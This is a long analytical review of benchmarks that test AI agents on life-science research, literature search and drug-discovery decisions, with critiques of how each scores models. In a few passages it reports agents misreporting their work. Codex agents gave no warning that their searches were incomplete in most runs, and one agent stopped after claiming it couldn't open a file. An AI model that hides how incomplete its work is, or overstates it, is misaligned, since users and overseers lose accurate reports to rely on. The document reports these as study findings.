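Another model in Google DeepMind's comparison scored 83.8% on the first set and 49.4% on the second, so the ranking depends on the question set. With only 23 difficult questions, the gap between 43.5% and 49.4% amounts to little more than one question.

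Anthropic concludes that current models perform on par with human experts. The comparison is loose, because a question counts as human-solvable if just one of up to five experts answered it correctly. A typical expert could therefore score well below 100% on the human-solvable questions. The Decoder notes that a larger or different panel might have solved some of the other 23 questions.

Opus 4.6 was less reliable on the human-difficult questions than on the human-solvable ones, a difference that an average score hides. Each model tried every question five times. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% on four or five attempts. On the human-difficult set, it solved only 44% that often and another 44% only once or twice. These percentages are consistent with nine solved questions, including four solved reliably and four where success may have been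 luck. A researcher who ran the agent once on a hard problem could not easily tell whether its answer was reliable.

Opus 4.6 often succeeded where experts had failed because it combined its analysis with knowledge of molecular profiles and mechanisms that a person would have had to assemble from many papers and databases. When its confidence was low, it tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. Recognising patterns is useful, but an agent that relies on it may do worse on data unlike anything published. Anthropic reports one question in which prior knowledge misled the model.

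Asking only for definite answers also limits what BioMysteryBench can test. Researchers usually know which gene they disabled and want to know how disabling it affected the cell. The benchmark tests whether an agent can extract a signal from messy data, which is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting those effects.

Genentech and Roche took a similar approach in CompBioBench, a set of 100 tasks that use synthetic data, or real data with identifying details removed or scrambled. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions.

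### Weighing evidence with a rubric

Some scientific questions have no single hidden fact to recover. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, each with a doctorate and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, including analysis, experimental design and translation (judging what laboratory results imply for patients). About 53% come with files such as images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. The model may browse the web, but it gives only one response and cannot ask what the user meant.

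One translation task concerns PILRA, a protein on immune cells. People with a less active form of PILRA have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, so an antibody that blocks the protein might help. The task describes an experiment in mice that carried human microglia, the brain's immune cells. Deleting PILRA from these cells made them move towards the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's and reduced inflammation, and the antibody had the same effects. The model must judge whether this is enough evidence from living animals to support the antibody as a treatment.

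All the evidence in the question favours the antibody, so the model has to draw on its own knowledge or research for the case against it. PILRA helps to restrain inflammation elsewhere in the body, and blocking it everywhere could do harm that would not appear in these mice, which lack a normal immune system. The antibody might also bind to immune cells in the blood, leaving less of it to reach the brain.

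The rubric has 11 criteria worth 72 points. Half of those points are for effects outside the brain, so a response that omitted these effects could score at most 50% and would fail. The direct answer to the question, that the experiment is not sufficient, earns only 5 points. A response could list every limitation, wrongly conclude that the evidence was strong enough, and still score 93%. The rubric therefore rewards knowing the considerations much more than weighing them against each other. It also has no penalties for irrelevant points, so a long list of caveats can only raise the score.

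Scientists wrote the tasks, and each one needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. This makes grading fairer, but it leaves out questions on which well-informed scientists disagree, so the tasks don't test how a model handles evidence that has not led to a consensus.

### LifeSciBench results

A model's rubric score is the share of available points it earns. The model passes a task if it scores at least 70%. DrugDiscoveryBench is stricter, requiring a model to meet every outcome criterion.

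| Model | Mean rubric score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, came first on a benchmark that OpenAI also built. All five models failed 171 of the tasks (22.8%) on every attempt. On 109 tasks, which may overlap with those 171, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. It often found relevant evidence or completed part of the reasoning but then missed a restriction or made an incomplete calculation.

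GPT-Rosalind was relatively strong at written judgement. It averaged 71.2% of the points on translation tasks, well above its overall score. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was largest on criteria about explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising or validating work, at about 8 to 9 points each. On criteria that required an exact output, such as a DNA construct, its lead was only 0.1 points.

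Both models passed a smaller share of tasks that came with attached files or web links. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links, while GPT-5.5 fell from 29.9% to 21.9%. The two groups contain different tasks, so files may not be the only cause. The result resembles the LABBench2 scores, which were also much lower when the evidence was in a figure or supplementary file. A model that can sensibly discuss a summary of a study may still be unable to extract the same evidence from the original files.

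Scores for newer models are hard to interpret because Vellum, a software company, reports 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol without stating whether these are rubric scores or pass rates. They would be a modest improvement on GPT-Rosalind's rubric score of 57.6%, but a very large one on its pass rate of 36.1%. They seem more likely to be rubric scores, because otherwise the pass rate would have more than doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

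### A right answer and a plausible wrong one

Another way to test an agent's judgement is to check what it leaves out. Kinas and colleagues wrote 30 queries about biomarkers, measurable features such as mutations that help predict a patient's response to a drug or the course of a disease. Most queries give a drug's target and a disease, and the agent returns its ten best candidates. For each query, experts chose one correct biomarker and one plausible wrong answer from related biology.

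One query is about smoothened and basal cell carcinoma. The right answer is PTCH1, whose protein normally keeps smoothened switched off. The wrong answer, CTNNB1, belongs to a different signalling pathway that is also linked to cancer. An agent that picked genes because they often appear in cancer papers might list both.

Eight of the 30 queries concern approved biomarkers that doctors already use, and the other 22 include much weaker candidates from early trials, laboratory work and large genetic screens.

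For query *i*, let *Lᵢ* be the agent's list, *pᵢ* the right answer and *nᵢ* the wrong one. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Over *N* queries:

- Positive sample rate (PSR) = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*pᵢ* ∈ *Lᵢ*]
- Negative sample rate (NSR) = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*nᵢ* ∉ *Lᵢ*]

PSR is the share of queries where the list includes the right answer, and NSR is the share where it excludes the wrong one. An agent that always returned an empty list would have an NSR of 100% and a PSR of 0%. A list of ten random genes would have almost as high an NSR. NSR therefore means little unless PSR is also high.

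The two rates give only a range for how often an agent included the right answer and left out the wrong one on the same query. If the right answer appears in 74.7% of lists and the wrong one is absent from 96.8%, then both are true of between 71.5% (74.7 + 96.8 − 100) and 74.7% of lists. The last column gives this range for each system.

| System | PSR | NSR | Right answer in and wrong answer out |
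|---|---|---|---|
| BioResearcher | 74.7% | 96.8% | 71.5% to 74.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 68.9% | 81.1% | 50.0% to 68.9% |
| CellType | 61.7% | 83.3% | 45.0% to 61.7% |
| Medea | 33.7% | 93.3% | 27.0% to 33.7% |
| An empty list | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Medea, another biomedical agent, came second on exclusion mainly because its lists contained few of the experts' choices, right or wrong. BioResearcher did well on both measures, and its range lies entirely above every other system's.

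BioResearcher's lead is still uncertain. Each query counts for 3.3 points, so its 5.8-point lead over Deep Research on PSR amounts to less than two queries. Deep Research's score had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. BioResearcher's 15.7-point lead on NSR amounts to nearly five queries and is harder to attribute to chance. Kinas and colleagues also wrote the queries for the kind of work their agent does.

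If each query is marked right or wrong, the average over three complete runs of 30 queries can change only in steps of 1/90, or about 1.1 percentage points. Neither headline figure, 74.7% or 96.8%, falls on one of these steps, so some runs must have had missing queries or partial credit.

At least one answer also conflicts with the instructions. The prompt defines a biomarker as something distinct from the drug's direct target, but the expected answer for trastuzumab deruxtecan, whose antibody binds HER2, is HER2, so an agent that followed the definition strictly would be marked wrong.

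The queries test discrimination only narrowly, because each has a single wrong answer. An agent could fill the other nine places on its list with poor suggestions without lowering its score. Having experts judge all ten suggestions would be slower but would show how many a drug developer could use.

### Findings that nobody had published

In all these tests, a model's training data may have included some of the material behind the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out with DBench-Bio, a benchmark that takes questions from new papers every month. They wanted to test derivation, which they define as combining established knowledge to infer something new.

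The process is automatic. A program collects abstracts from leading journals in 12 fields of biology and medicine. A language model turns the main finding of each abstract into a question and an answer in the form of a short list of points. A model then removes question-answer pairs that are unclear, off topic or about a minor detail. The first two editions had 4,231 questions from December 2025 and 3,791 from January 2026. Agents could search PubMed, but for the December questions the search returned only papers dated before 30 November 2025, so they couldn't find the paper with the answer.

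On DBench-Bio, an LLM judge scored each response from 1 to 5 against the published finding. All the models, which dated from 2025 and early 2026, scored low. Those using extended reasoning also scored low on these new findings, even though they scored above 90% on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of established knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash led on MMLU-Pro but did relatively poorly on DBench-Bio.

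Giving GPT-5-Mini a PubMed search tool made little difference to its score, but the score improved when the model used the same tool inside an agent loop, where it could reason about each result before choosing its next action. A more elaborate design with separate roles for planning, searching, reasoning and criticism did about as well as the simple loop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the search results mostly repeated information the model could already produce without them. If so, the gain came from how the agent used the literature rather than from access to it. The loops also gave the model more steps, which could explain part of the improvement.

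GPT-5.2 alone did better than the agents built on GPT-5-Mini, so the loop did not make up for the weaker model. Agents built on stronger models did better than both.

In one example, the model failed to explain how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. It suggested that brusatol suppresses NRF2, a protein that protects cells from chemical stress, and added several common cancer pathways. The new paper instead found that brusatol binds an enzyme called P4HA2 and causes the cell to break it down. Losing the enzyme reduces the cell's production of lactate and, through changes to the proteins that package DNA, turns down a gene needed for cell division.

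Yang and colleagues class this as a mechanism error, but probably nobody could have derived the published answer from earlier papers. Existing knowledge might make P4HA2 one of many candidates, but picking it out takes an experiment. The model's answer might even describe a second, real effect of the drug. A low score on such a question is therefore weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

Other questions have the opposite fault, in that a model could do well on them from memory even though the source paper is new. One asks for the main ways cancer cells themselves help tumours escape the immune system. The expected answer lists mechanisms that textbooks already cover, such as impaired antigen presentation and the protein PD-L1. Some findings may also have appeared as preprints months before the journal article, so a model could have been trained on them.

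We can learn most about an agent's reasoning from failures where it could have done better with the available evidence. In one case, an agent had to explain how a pipefish protein boosts immunity. It skipped the search tool, reasoned from what similar fish proteins do, and gave a detailed but wrong explanation. A search might not have found the answer, but it could have shown the agent that little had been published about the protein, which would have been a good reason to answer more cautiously.

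## Listing the drugs in development

Most of the questions so far had one or a few right answers. Drug companies and investors often need a complete list of the drug assets that match a disease, a target or a set of conditions, with each asset's owner, stage of development and mechanism (how the drug acts on the body). *Hunt Globally* (Vinogradova, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such requests. One asks for every asset that targets LAT1, a protein that carries amino acids into cells, at any stage and for any disease, but excludes drugs for which LAT1 is only a secondary target.

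A company whose list of drugs in development is incomplete can miss the chance to bid for a valuable one. For example, Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026) reports that Bayer agreed to pay the Chinese company Hansoh Pharma $150 million upfront, and up to $3.1 billion more, for the rights outside China to one experimental cancer drug.

### Why the records are hard to search

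*Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) counts 22,940 drugs in development in January 2026, using a database that the data company Citeline has kept since 1980. Citeline normally reviews any drug whose record has not been updated for a year, and removes it from the active list if nothing confirms that work continues. A software project paused these reviews in 2024, which probably inflated the count for January 2025. After Citeline worked through much of the backlog, the number of active preclinical drugs fell 14%, from 12,704 to 10,929. An agent that relied on the earlier records could have listed many dormant programmes as active.

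Other programmes are missing from every public source because large companies tend not to disclose drugs before human trials. Even a perfect agent could list only announced drugs. Much of the curated data is also behind a paywall, so an agent without a subscription has to assemble the same facts from company websites, trial registries, patents and local news.

Many of those sources are not in English. Xinhua, citing the Chinese data provider Pharmcube, reports that 827 drug candidates from Chinese companies entered human trials for the first time in 2025, 47.4% of the world total. Some of these drugs appear in the local press well before any English-language report.

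Drugs, like genes, go by many names, including laboratory codes, brand names and transliterations. *LLM-Based Agents for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova et al., 2025) gives the example of Utrogestan, a brand of progesterone. It also cites a US Food and Drug Administration exercise that reduced 7,892 ways of writing drug names in reports of opioid side effects to 92 ingredients. An agent that doesn't recognize different names for the same drug will list it several times.

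Wrong entries in a list of drugs are easier to find than omissions. A reader who doubts an entry can look up the drug and discover that it acts on another target, but finding a missing drug requires a better search or somebody who already knows about it. Benchmark makers can likewise check an agent's answers one by one, but they need a complete answer key to measure recall, and nobody has one for drugs in development.

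### Competitors from an investor's memos

Bioptic, a San Francisco company that sells an agent for this work, has built two benchmarks that handle the lack of an answer key in different ways. The first, by Vinogradov and colleagues, gives the agent a disease and asks it to name the competing drugs. Its answer key comes from lists that human analysts had already made.

The lists come from a private biotech investment fund, which writes a memo when it considers a company or a disease. From 210 memos, the team kept 73 written between 2019 and 2025 that covered at least one drug or the competition for a disease. A group of agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the drugs under review, the diseases and the competitors, and had to quote the memo for each item. On ten memos set aside for testing, the agents extracted everything the memo writers had marked. Another agent merged duplicate disease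 names such as "NHL" and "Non-Hodgkin lymphoma", and experts corrected the result. That left 105 diseases, and the 50 with the most recent mentions became the test set.

Recall for a disease is the share of the fund's listed competitors that the agent names, and an LLM judge matches aliases. The benchmark averages recall over the 50 diseases. In the main results, a model called the validator first removes any drug it doesn't classify as a real competitor, as it would in Bioptic's product. The table also gives results without this filter. OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity Labs are general products that browse the web at length and report what they find.

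| System | Recall with filter | Recall without filter | Precision without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent | 83% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 65% | 67.1% | 93.3% |
| Perplexity Labs | 60% | 62.9% | 86.5% |

Deep Research was slightly more precise than Bioptic's agent but found far fewer of the fund's competitors. The precision figures are based on the validator's judgements, because a drug missing from the memos may still be a real competitor. Vinogradov and colleagues say they don't assume the lists are complete, and the fund's analysts confirmed some additional competitors that the agent had found. The 83% is therefore a share of the drugs that one fund had noticed, and it isn't affected by drugs that both the analysts and the agent missed.

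Many of the listed drugs were also well known. OpenAI's o3-pro had a recall of 67% without web access, slightly higher than Deep Research's. On the diseases where o3-pro recalled few competitors, other models without web access also did much worse, while the performance of agents that searched repeatedly fell less.

### Checking the details of each drug

The memo benchmark also tests ten attributes of each drug, with a separate scoring rule for each attribute. Vinogradov and colleagues compared Deep Research with their own simpler agent, which searches in up to 12 rounds.

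| Attribute | Bioptic's simpler agent | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and regulatory status | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Company information | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Target | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Other names | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mechanism | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Other diseases the drug might treat | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Average of all ten | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Some of these differences come from the scoring rules. One matching target is enough for full marks, but for the mechanism, the grader splits the memo's description into separate statements and counts how many appear in the answer. The company score is zero if the website is wrong, even if the rest is right.

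The grader accepts any development stage at least as advanced as the one in the fund's memo, because drugs may have advanced since the fund wrote it. An agent that described every drug as approved would pass this check, although a buyer would care a great deal whether a drug is in phase 1 or on the market.

The fund's analysts needed about 3 hours per drug with the agent, compared with 2.5 days before. The paper describes this as roughly 20 times faster, which is correct only if each day is counted as 24 hours of work. With eight-hour days, it is about seven times faster.

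### Queries written backwards from a known drug

Bioptic's second benchmark covers asset scouting, the search for drugs that a company might buy, license or invest in. If somebody builds an answer key by searching for drugs that match a query, the key will contain mostly what that kind of search can find. Vinogradova and colleagues therefore started from drugs and wrote queries to fit them:

1. They chose two to five news sources in each of ten regions, including China, Japan, Brazil and Germany. Two deep-research agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google, searched each source in its own language for announcements such as a new trial authorisation. The agents avoided specific drug and company names, which would have led them to well-known drugs. This produced 1,255 assets.
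2. Another agent checked that each asset was a real drug, matched its local and English names, and looked up its current stage, owner, mechanism and trials. It had to support each fact with a link and a quotation. The team then removed false entries, most globally approved drugs and drugs with heavy US press coverage, leaving 798.
3. A program counted the pages of Google results for each drug in English and in its home language. For part of the final set, the team required at most nine pages in English and at least one in the home language.
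4. GPT-5.2 wrote a query for each chosen drug, following templates drawn from 48 real investor queries. It could not use names, codes, trial numbers or rare aliases, and it replaced some specific details with broader categories so that other drugs would also match.
5. A validator model checked that the drug met every condition in the query. If it didn't, GPT-5.2 rewrote the query and the validator checked it again. Experts then reviewed the pairs and edited the queries.

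Some of the resulting queries need a second search inside the first. One query is for small-molecule cancer drugs that change how cells display fragments of protein to the immune system. Each drug must be no further than phase 2, have worked against tumours in living animals, and have no more than three direct competitors at a more advanced stage. To check the last condition, the agent has to list each drug's competitors.

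The test set has 22 pairs, each a query and one known drug. The second column of the table gives recall as the number of known drugs found.

| System | Known drugs found, of 22 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent | About 16 | 73.0% | 87.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 14 | 63.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 12 | 54.5% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 45.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
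| GPT-5.2 Pro | 8 | 36.4% | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 18.2% | 68.3% | 28.7% |

This Bioptic Agent uses GPT-5.2 as its main model, but it found about four times as many of the known drugs as GPT-5.2 alone. It shares only its name with the 2025 version, which merged three parallel runs of a simpler search.

Bioptic Agent's lead over the best general system, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, is less certain. It found about two more known drugs, and finding 16 in 22 queries is compatible with a true recall anywhere from roughly 52% to 87%. Most of the 20-point gap in F1 comes from precision. If Deep Think matched Bioptic Agent's precision and kept its own recall, its F1 would be about 74%.

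### What one known drug can show about completeness

An LLM judge decides whether each returned list contains the known drug under any of its names. Let *Rᵢ* be 1 if the list for query *i* contains it and 0 if not. Over *N* queries:

- Recall = (1/*N*) × Σ *Rᵢ*
- Precision = (returned drugs that a second judge accepts, over all queries) / (all returned drugs, over all queries)

The result for a single query doesn't show how complete an agent's list is, because recall counts only the one known drug. If 100 drugs match the query, an agent would get full recall by returning only the known drug and zero recall by returning the other 99.

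The known drugs come from regional news, and the team deliberately favoured obscure ones, so recall here better estimates how often an agent finds a drug with little English coverage. The agent's recall over all matching drugs is probably higher, because many of the others are easier to find. An average over many queries could estimate that broader recall if the known drugs were picked at random from all the drugs that match. An agent that finds 60% of the matching drugs would then have a 60% chance of finding the known one.

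Starting from the drug also doesn't entirely remove the influence of the search method. A drug could enter the benchmark only if OpenAI's or Google's agent had found it in one of the chosen news sources, so no system is penalized for missing drugs that neither agent could find or that those sources didn't report.

Precision has a different weakness: it pools the drugs from all queries, so long lists count for more. Suppose an agent returns 200 drugs for one query, 180 of them correct, and 10 drugs for each of the other 21, five of them correct. Its pooled precision is 285/410, or about 70%, although it was only 50% precise on 21 of the 22 queries. Duplicates could also raise precision, since a correct drug listed under two names may count twice. The F1 score combines a share of queries with a share of returned drugs, so it doesn't describe the quality of any one list.

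The judge's decisions are also uncertain. When experts audited drugs it had accepted, they agreed with 88%. If that rate holds for Bioptic Agent's lists, experts would accept about 77% of the drugs it returned, plus any that the judge wrongly rejected. The true precision could be anywhere from 77% to about 90%.

### The validator's two roles

Bioptic Agent uses the same validator that checked the queries in the fifth step to decide which drugs to keep. This could raise the agent's recall. For every query in the benchmark, the validator had already accepted the known drug, or GPT-5.2 had rewritten the query until it did. The agent was therefore unlikely to discard that drug after finding it, an advantage the other systems did not have. On a new query from a real investor, the validator might misread a condition and reject a good match.

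The effect on precision may matter more, since precision accounts for most of the lead. The judge that measures precision is a separate model from the validator, running on GPT-5.1 rather than GPT-5-mini, and Vinogradova and colleagues kept its instructions the same across experiments. However, both models split a query into small conditions and look up the evidence for each, and the paper cites the same 88% expert audit in support of both. If both interpret an unclear condition the same way, such as how important LAT1 must be to a drug's action, Bioptic Agent will already have removed the drugs that the judge would reject. A competitor with a different but equally reasonable interpretation would lose marks.

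Expert review of the queries reduces the first problem, because a person could correct a query that only the validator found clear. The separate judge reduces the second, but it can't remove errors that the two models share. Some of the precision gain is real, since users benefit when an agent checks its own list. In the memo benchmark, the team passed every system's list through the validator. Doing the same here would show how much of the lead comes from that filtering. Having experts grade lists from several systems, without knowing which system produced each one, would show whether the judge favours one of them.

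### How Bioptic Agent searches

Bioptic Agent works in rounds and divides the search into a tree of directions. For a query about drugs that target RNA in chronic hepatitis B, one branch covered a type of RNA drug in Asia-Pacific countries. That branch then split into narrower searches, such as those covering Japan and Taiwan. Another branch looked for drugs that appear in regulators' notices before the company mentions them.

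In each round, two copies of GPT-5.2 search in the chosen direction, one mainly in English and one in Chinese, so that the agent can find drugs with no English coverage. The validator removes candidates that fail a condition and records why. A deduplication step then searches for each drug's other names and merges repeated entries. Finally, a model called the coach reviews the agent's findings, the websites it has visited and the reasons candidates failed. It proposes three narrower directions that don't overlap, to stop the agent from returning to the same sources.

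The agent also has to decide which direction to pursue next. It gives each search a reward:

*r* = *p* × *n*

Here *p* is the share of returned candidates that the validator accepts, and *n* is the number of accepted drugs that the agent had not found before. A search that returns 20 candidates, 10 of them valid and 4 of those new, scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. A search that returns 5 candidates, 4 of them valid and 3 of those new, scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the agent favours the second direction even though it added one fewer new drug. The rule discourages both long lists of poor guesses and repeated discovery of the same drugs.

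A search that always followed the highest reward might never try a promising but unexplored direction. The agent therefore ranks the branches at each fork by

*W*/*N* + 1.2 × √(log *Nₚ* / *N*)

where *W* is the total reward from a branch, *N* is the number of times the agent has searched it and *Nₚ* is the same count for the parent branch. The first term is the average reward. The second term is large for branches that the agent has rarely visited, and a branch it has never visited comes before all others.

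### What more computation added

Bioptic Agent's F1 score rose quickly over the first rounds and levelled off at about 80%. Vinogradova and colleagues compared it with a simple loop in which GPT-5.2 gets a list of the drugs it has already found and searches for more. The loop improved more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score, so extra time alone doesn't explain Bioptic Agent's score.

A reduced version of Bioptic Agent kept the coach, validator and deduplication but had no tree and no separate searches for each language. It matched the full agent for about five rounds and then stalled. By the tenth round it had run 50 searches, compared with 20 for the full agent. Because the reduced version lacked both features, the comparison can't show whether the tree or the Chinese searches made the difference.

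The levelling-off also doesn't mean that the agent had found nearly everything, because recall for a query can't rise any further once the agent finds the known drug. If the next round found 50 more matching drugs, a buyer would have a much better list, but the F1 score would change only through precision.

### Tests with a complete answer key

Recall can measure how complete an agent's list is when the benchmark has every correct answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) aims for this with 900 web research questions on many subjects. Most specify a source or a fixed period, such as World Bank data for 2023, so that the correct answers don't change. Three reviewers independently researched each question to check the answer key.

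Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had an average F1 of 81.9% but returned exactly the right set for only 66.1% of questions. On another 10.3%, it found every correct answer but added wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues describe two opposite faults, stopping too early and adding doubtful answers. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. These models are about a year old, but newer ones have similar difficulty with larger collections.

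In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked three agents without internet access to find every document in a fixed collection that met a condition. Existing labels identified all the correct documents, about 5% of each collection. One of the ten tasks was to find every medical paper that reports a particular side effect, such as kidney injury. The table gives averages over all ten tasks. The baseline is GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model that read every document.

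| System | Recall | Precision | Cost relative to GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 62.8% | 64.9% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 69.6% | 65.0% | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 81.9% | 60.9% | 10.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1 |

The agents could usually recognise a matching document when they read it, with F1 scores of 93% to 94% on samples of 100 documents, half of them matches. The two Codex agents wrote rules to filter the documents and read only a small part of each collection. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to the whole, recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for one Codex agent and from 84.3% to 53.1% for the other. Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among many smaller models, and its recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%. The fall in recall is a better sign of a search problem than the high F1 scores on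 the samples, where precision is easier because there are far fewer wrong documents to pick by mistake.

An agent searching for drugs in development can't read the whole web, so it has to choose where to look. But for a fixed source, such as a licensed drug database, a company could have a cheap model read every record and a stronger model check the matches. Zhang and colleagues suggest this combination for document collections, and it would address GPT-6 Luna's low precision.

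In 184 of 200 runs, the Codex agents did not acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned only a limitation of its method.

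## Making decisions from preclinical and trial data

A company that knows which rival drugs exist still has to decide what to do with its own. Suppose its chemists have a compound that blocks a cancer protein. They can afford to make and test only a few variants, so they must choose which to make next. A biologist then has to decide whether the test results are sound or whether something else, such as an unhealthy batch of cells, produced the apparent effect. If the compound reaches patients, a statistician has to judge whether it helped them. After each stage, the company must decide whether to continue, pay for more evidence or stop.

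Three benchmarks from 2026 test how well models make decisions from preclinical and trial data. In all three, models were better at extracting information from the data than at choosing what to do with it.

### Choosing the next compound

OpenAI released MedChemBench in November 2026. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces it as a test of how well models read molecular structures, interpret experiments and choose which compounds to test next. Its 99 problems come from 117 papers and patents and involve 761 molecules.

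A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), says that each problem is set partway through a past project and gives the model the target, the researchers' goal, the compounds they had already studied and some of the results. OpenAI withholds what the researchers found next and uses it as the answer key. In 48 of the 99 problems, the model chooses which molecule to take forward, and in 26 it predicts how a change to a molecule would alter its properties. The rest cover absorption and metabolism, design, safety, synthesis and how assays (laboratory tests) work.

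One problem concerns PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers are trying to block. The model receives the structures of three related compounds and earlier experimental results. For each compound, it must predict how strongly the compound blocks PRMT5 inside cells, how easily it crosses cell membranes and how fast liver enzymes break it down. All three properties matter for a drug taken as a pill, because it has to pass through the gut wall and survive the liver before it can act on its target.

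A chemist might ask which change to the molecule strengthens its effect on PRMT5, and whether that change also makes it harder to absorb or easier to break down. In the withheld experiments, compound 23 blocked PRMT5 at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed membranes more easily and broke down more slowly. A model that ranked one compound first on every property would therefore make at least one mistake. A team whose earlier compounds were potent but poorly absorbed would probably prefer 24, while a team that still lacked potency would prefer 23.

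An exact numerical prediction earns full marks, and one that is double or half the measured value earns half marks. For example, if compound 23 blocked PRMT5 at a concentration of 10 units (an invented figure), a prediction of 20 would earn half marks.

### Where the 84.5% comes from

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% on MedChemBench, compared with 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 82.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's paper on the benchmark predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so the breakdown below is for GPT-6 Astra, whose overall score is almost the same.

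| Ability | Average share of the marks | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Building the correct molecular structure | 37.5% | 95.4% |
| Explaining the evidence | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Ranking and selecting compounds | 17.5% | 50.4% |
| Predicting properties | 8.9% | 47.0% |

Structure and explanation carry 73% of the marks, so a model could score 73% without selecting a single compound correctly. If GPT-6 Astra became perfect at those two abilities and no better at the others, its score would be about 87%. This weighting is why MedChemBench can be close to its ceiling, as OpenAI acknowledges in its paper, even though the best models get only about half the marks for choosing a compound. A harder version would need to give more weight to selection and prediction.

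Recent progress has also come mainly from handling structures. GPT-6 Astra scored 25 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and 48 points more on structure, which accounts for roughly 18 of the 25. All 11 models in OpenAI's paper scored between 43.6% and 52.8% on selection and between 37.7% and 47.0% on prediction, so those two abilities together can account for only about 2.5 points of the gain. The improvement in structures is still useful, because if a model gets a structure wrong, any judgement it then makes about the molecule's properties concerns a different substance. On one problem that required a molecule with an 18-atom ring, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts, building a 15-atom ring instead.

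The narrow range of scores on selection and prediction could mean that all the models share a weakness, or that the problems don't contain enough evidence to determine the answer. Chemists make and test compounds because they can't reliably predict the results. 日本時事新聞 reports that many of the numerical answers come from a single past study, whose measurements may not hold elsewhere. Scores from experienced medicinal chemists on the same problems would show how much of the missing half of the score a model could gain.

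OpenAI can't rule out that the models saw the source papers in training, but a model that remembered those papers well should have done best on the withheld results, where the models did worst. The models had one attempt at each answer and no tools. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, reports that OpenAI has proposed a version for agents, which could look up information, run calculations and revise their work.

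### Deciding whether an assay result is sound

*TxBench-PP*, built by the company LatchBio, already tests agents that use tools. Each of its 100 tasks supplies data files from preclinical experiments on small-molecule drugs, with the notes needed to read them. The agent analyses the files with code and submits an answer in a fixed format, and a program passes it only if every required part is right. LatchBio dropped tasks that an agent could answer without examining the data, and tasks where reasonable analyses led to conflicting answers.

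LatchBio tested 16 combinations of 11 models and three harnesses, running each combination three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 59.3% of its attempts in Pi, a simple harness with three tools. Its 95% confidence interval (51.1% to 67.6%) overlaps with those of the next few systems. Opus 4.8 solved 72 tasks at least once but only 41 on all three attempts.

Reviewers at LatchBio read 1,834 failed runs. In 67% of them, the agent examined the data and ran a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. In another 12%, it found the right answer and then abandoned it. The table covers the failures in which the reviewers could identify a scientific error.

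| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable method | 40% | In a gene-disabling experiment, the agent kept molecular guides that cut several genes at once, which made unimportant genes look essential |
| Badly chosen cut-off | 31% | The agent accepted all 33 proteins that a compound bound at all, when only 8 bound it strongly |
| Misread image | 10% | The agent counted debris from dead cells as living miniature tissues |
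| Memory over data | 10% | The agent calculated the strongest link between a compound and a gene, then reported a well-known textbook pair instead |
| Claim beyond the data | 10% | The agent reported that tumours had shrunk when they had only stopped growing |

Some errors could look like careful work. In one quality-control task, agents threw out many wells as faulty when a toxic compound had killed the cells in them. These wells were positive controls, which scientists include to confirm that an assay can detect cell death. Agents passed this task in only 18% of runs.

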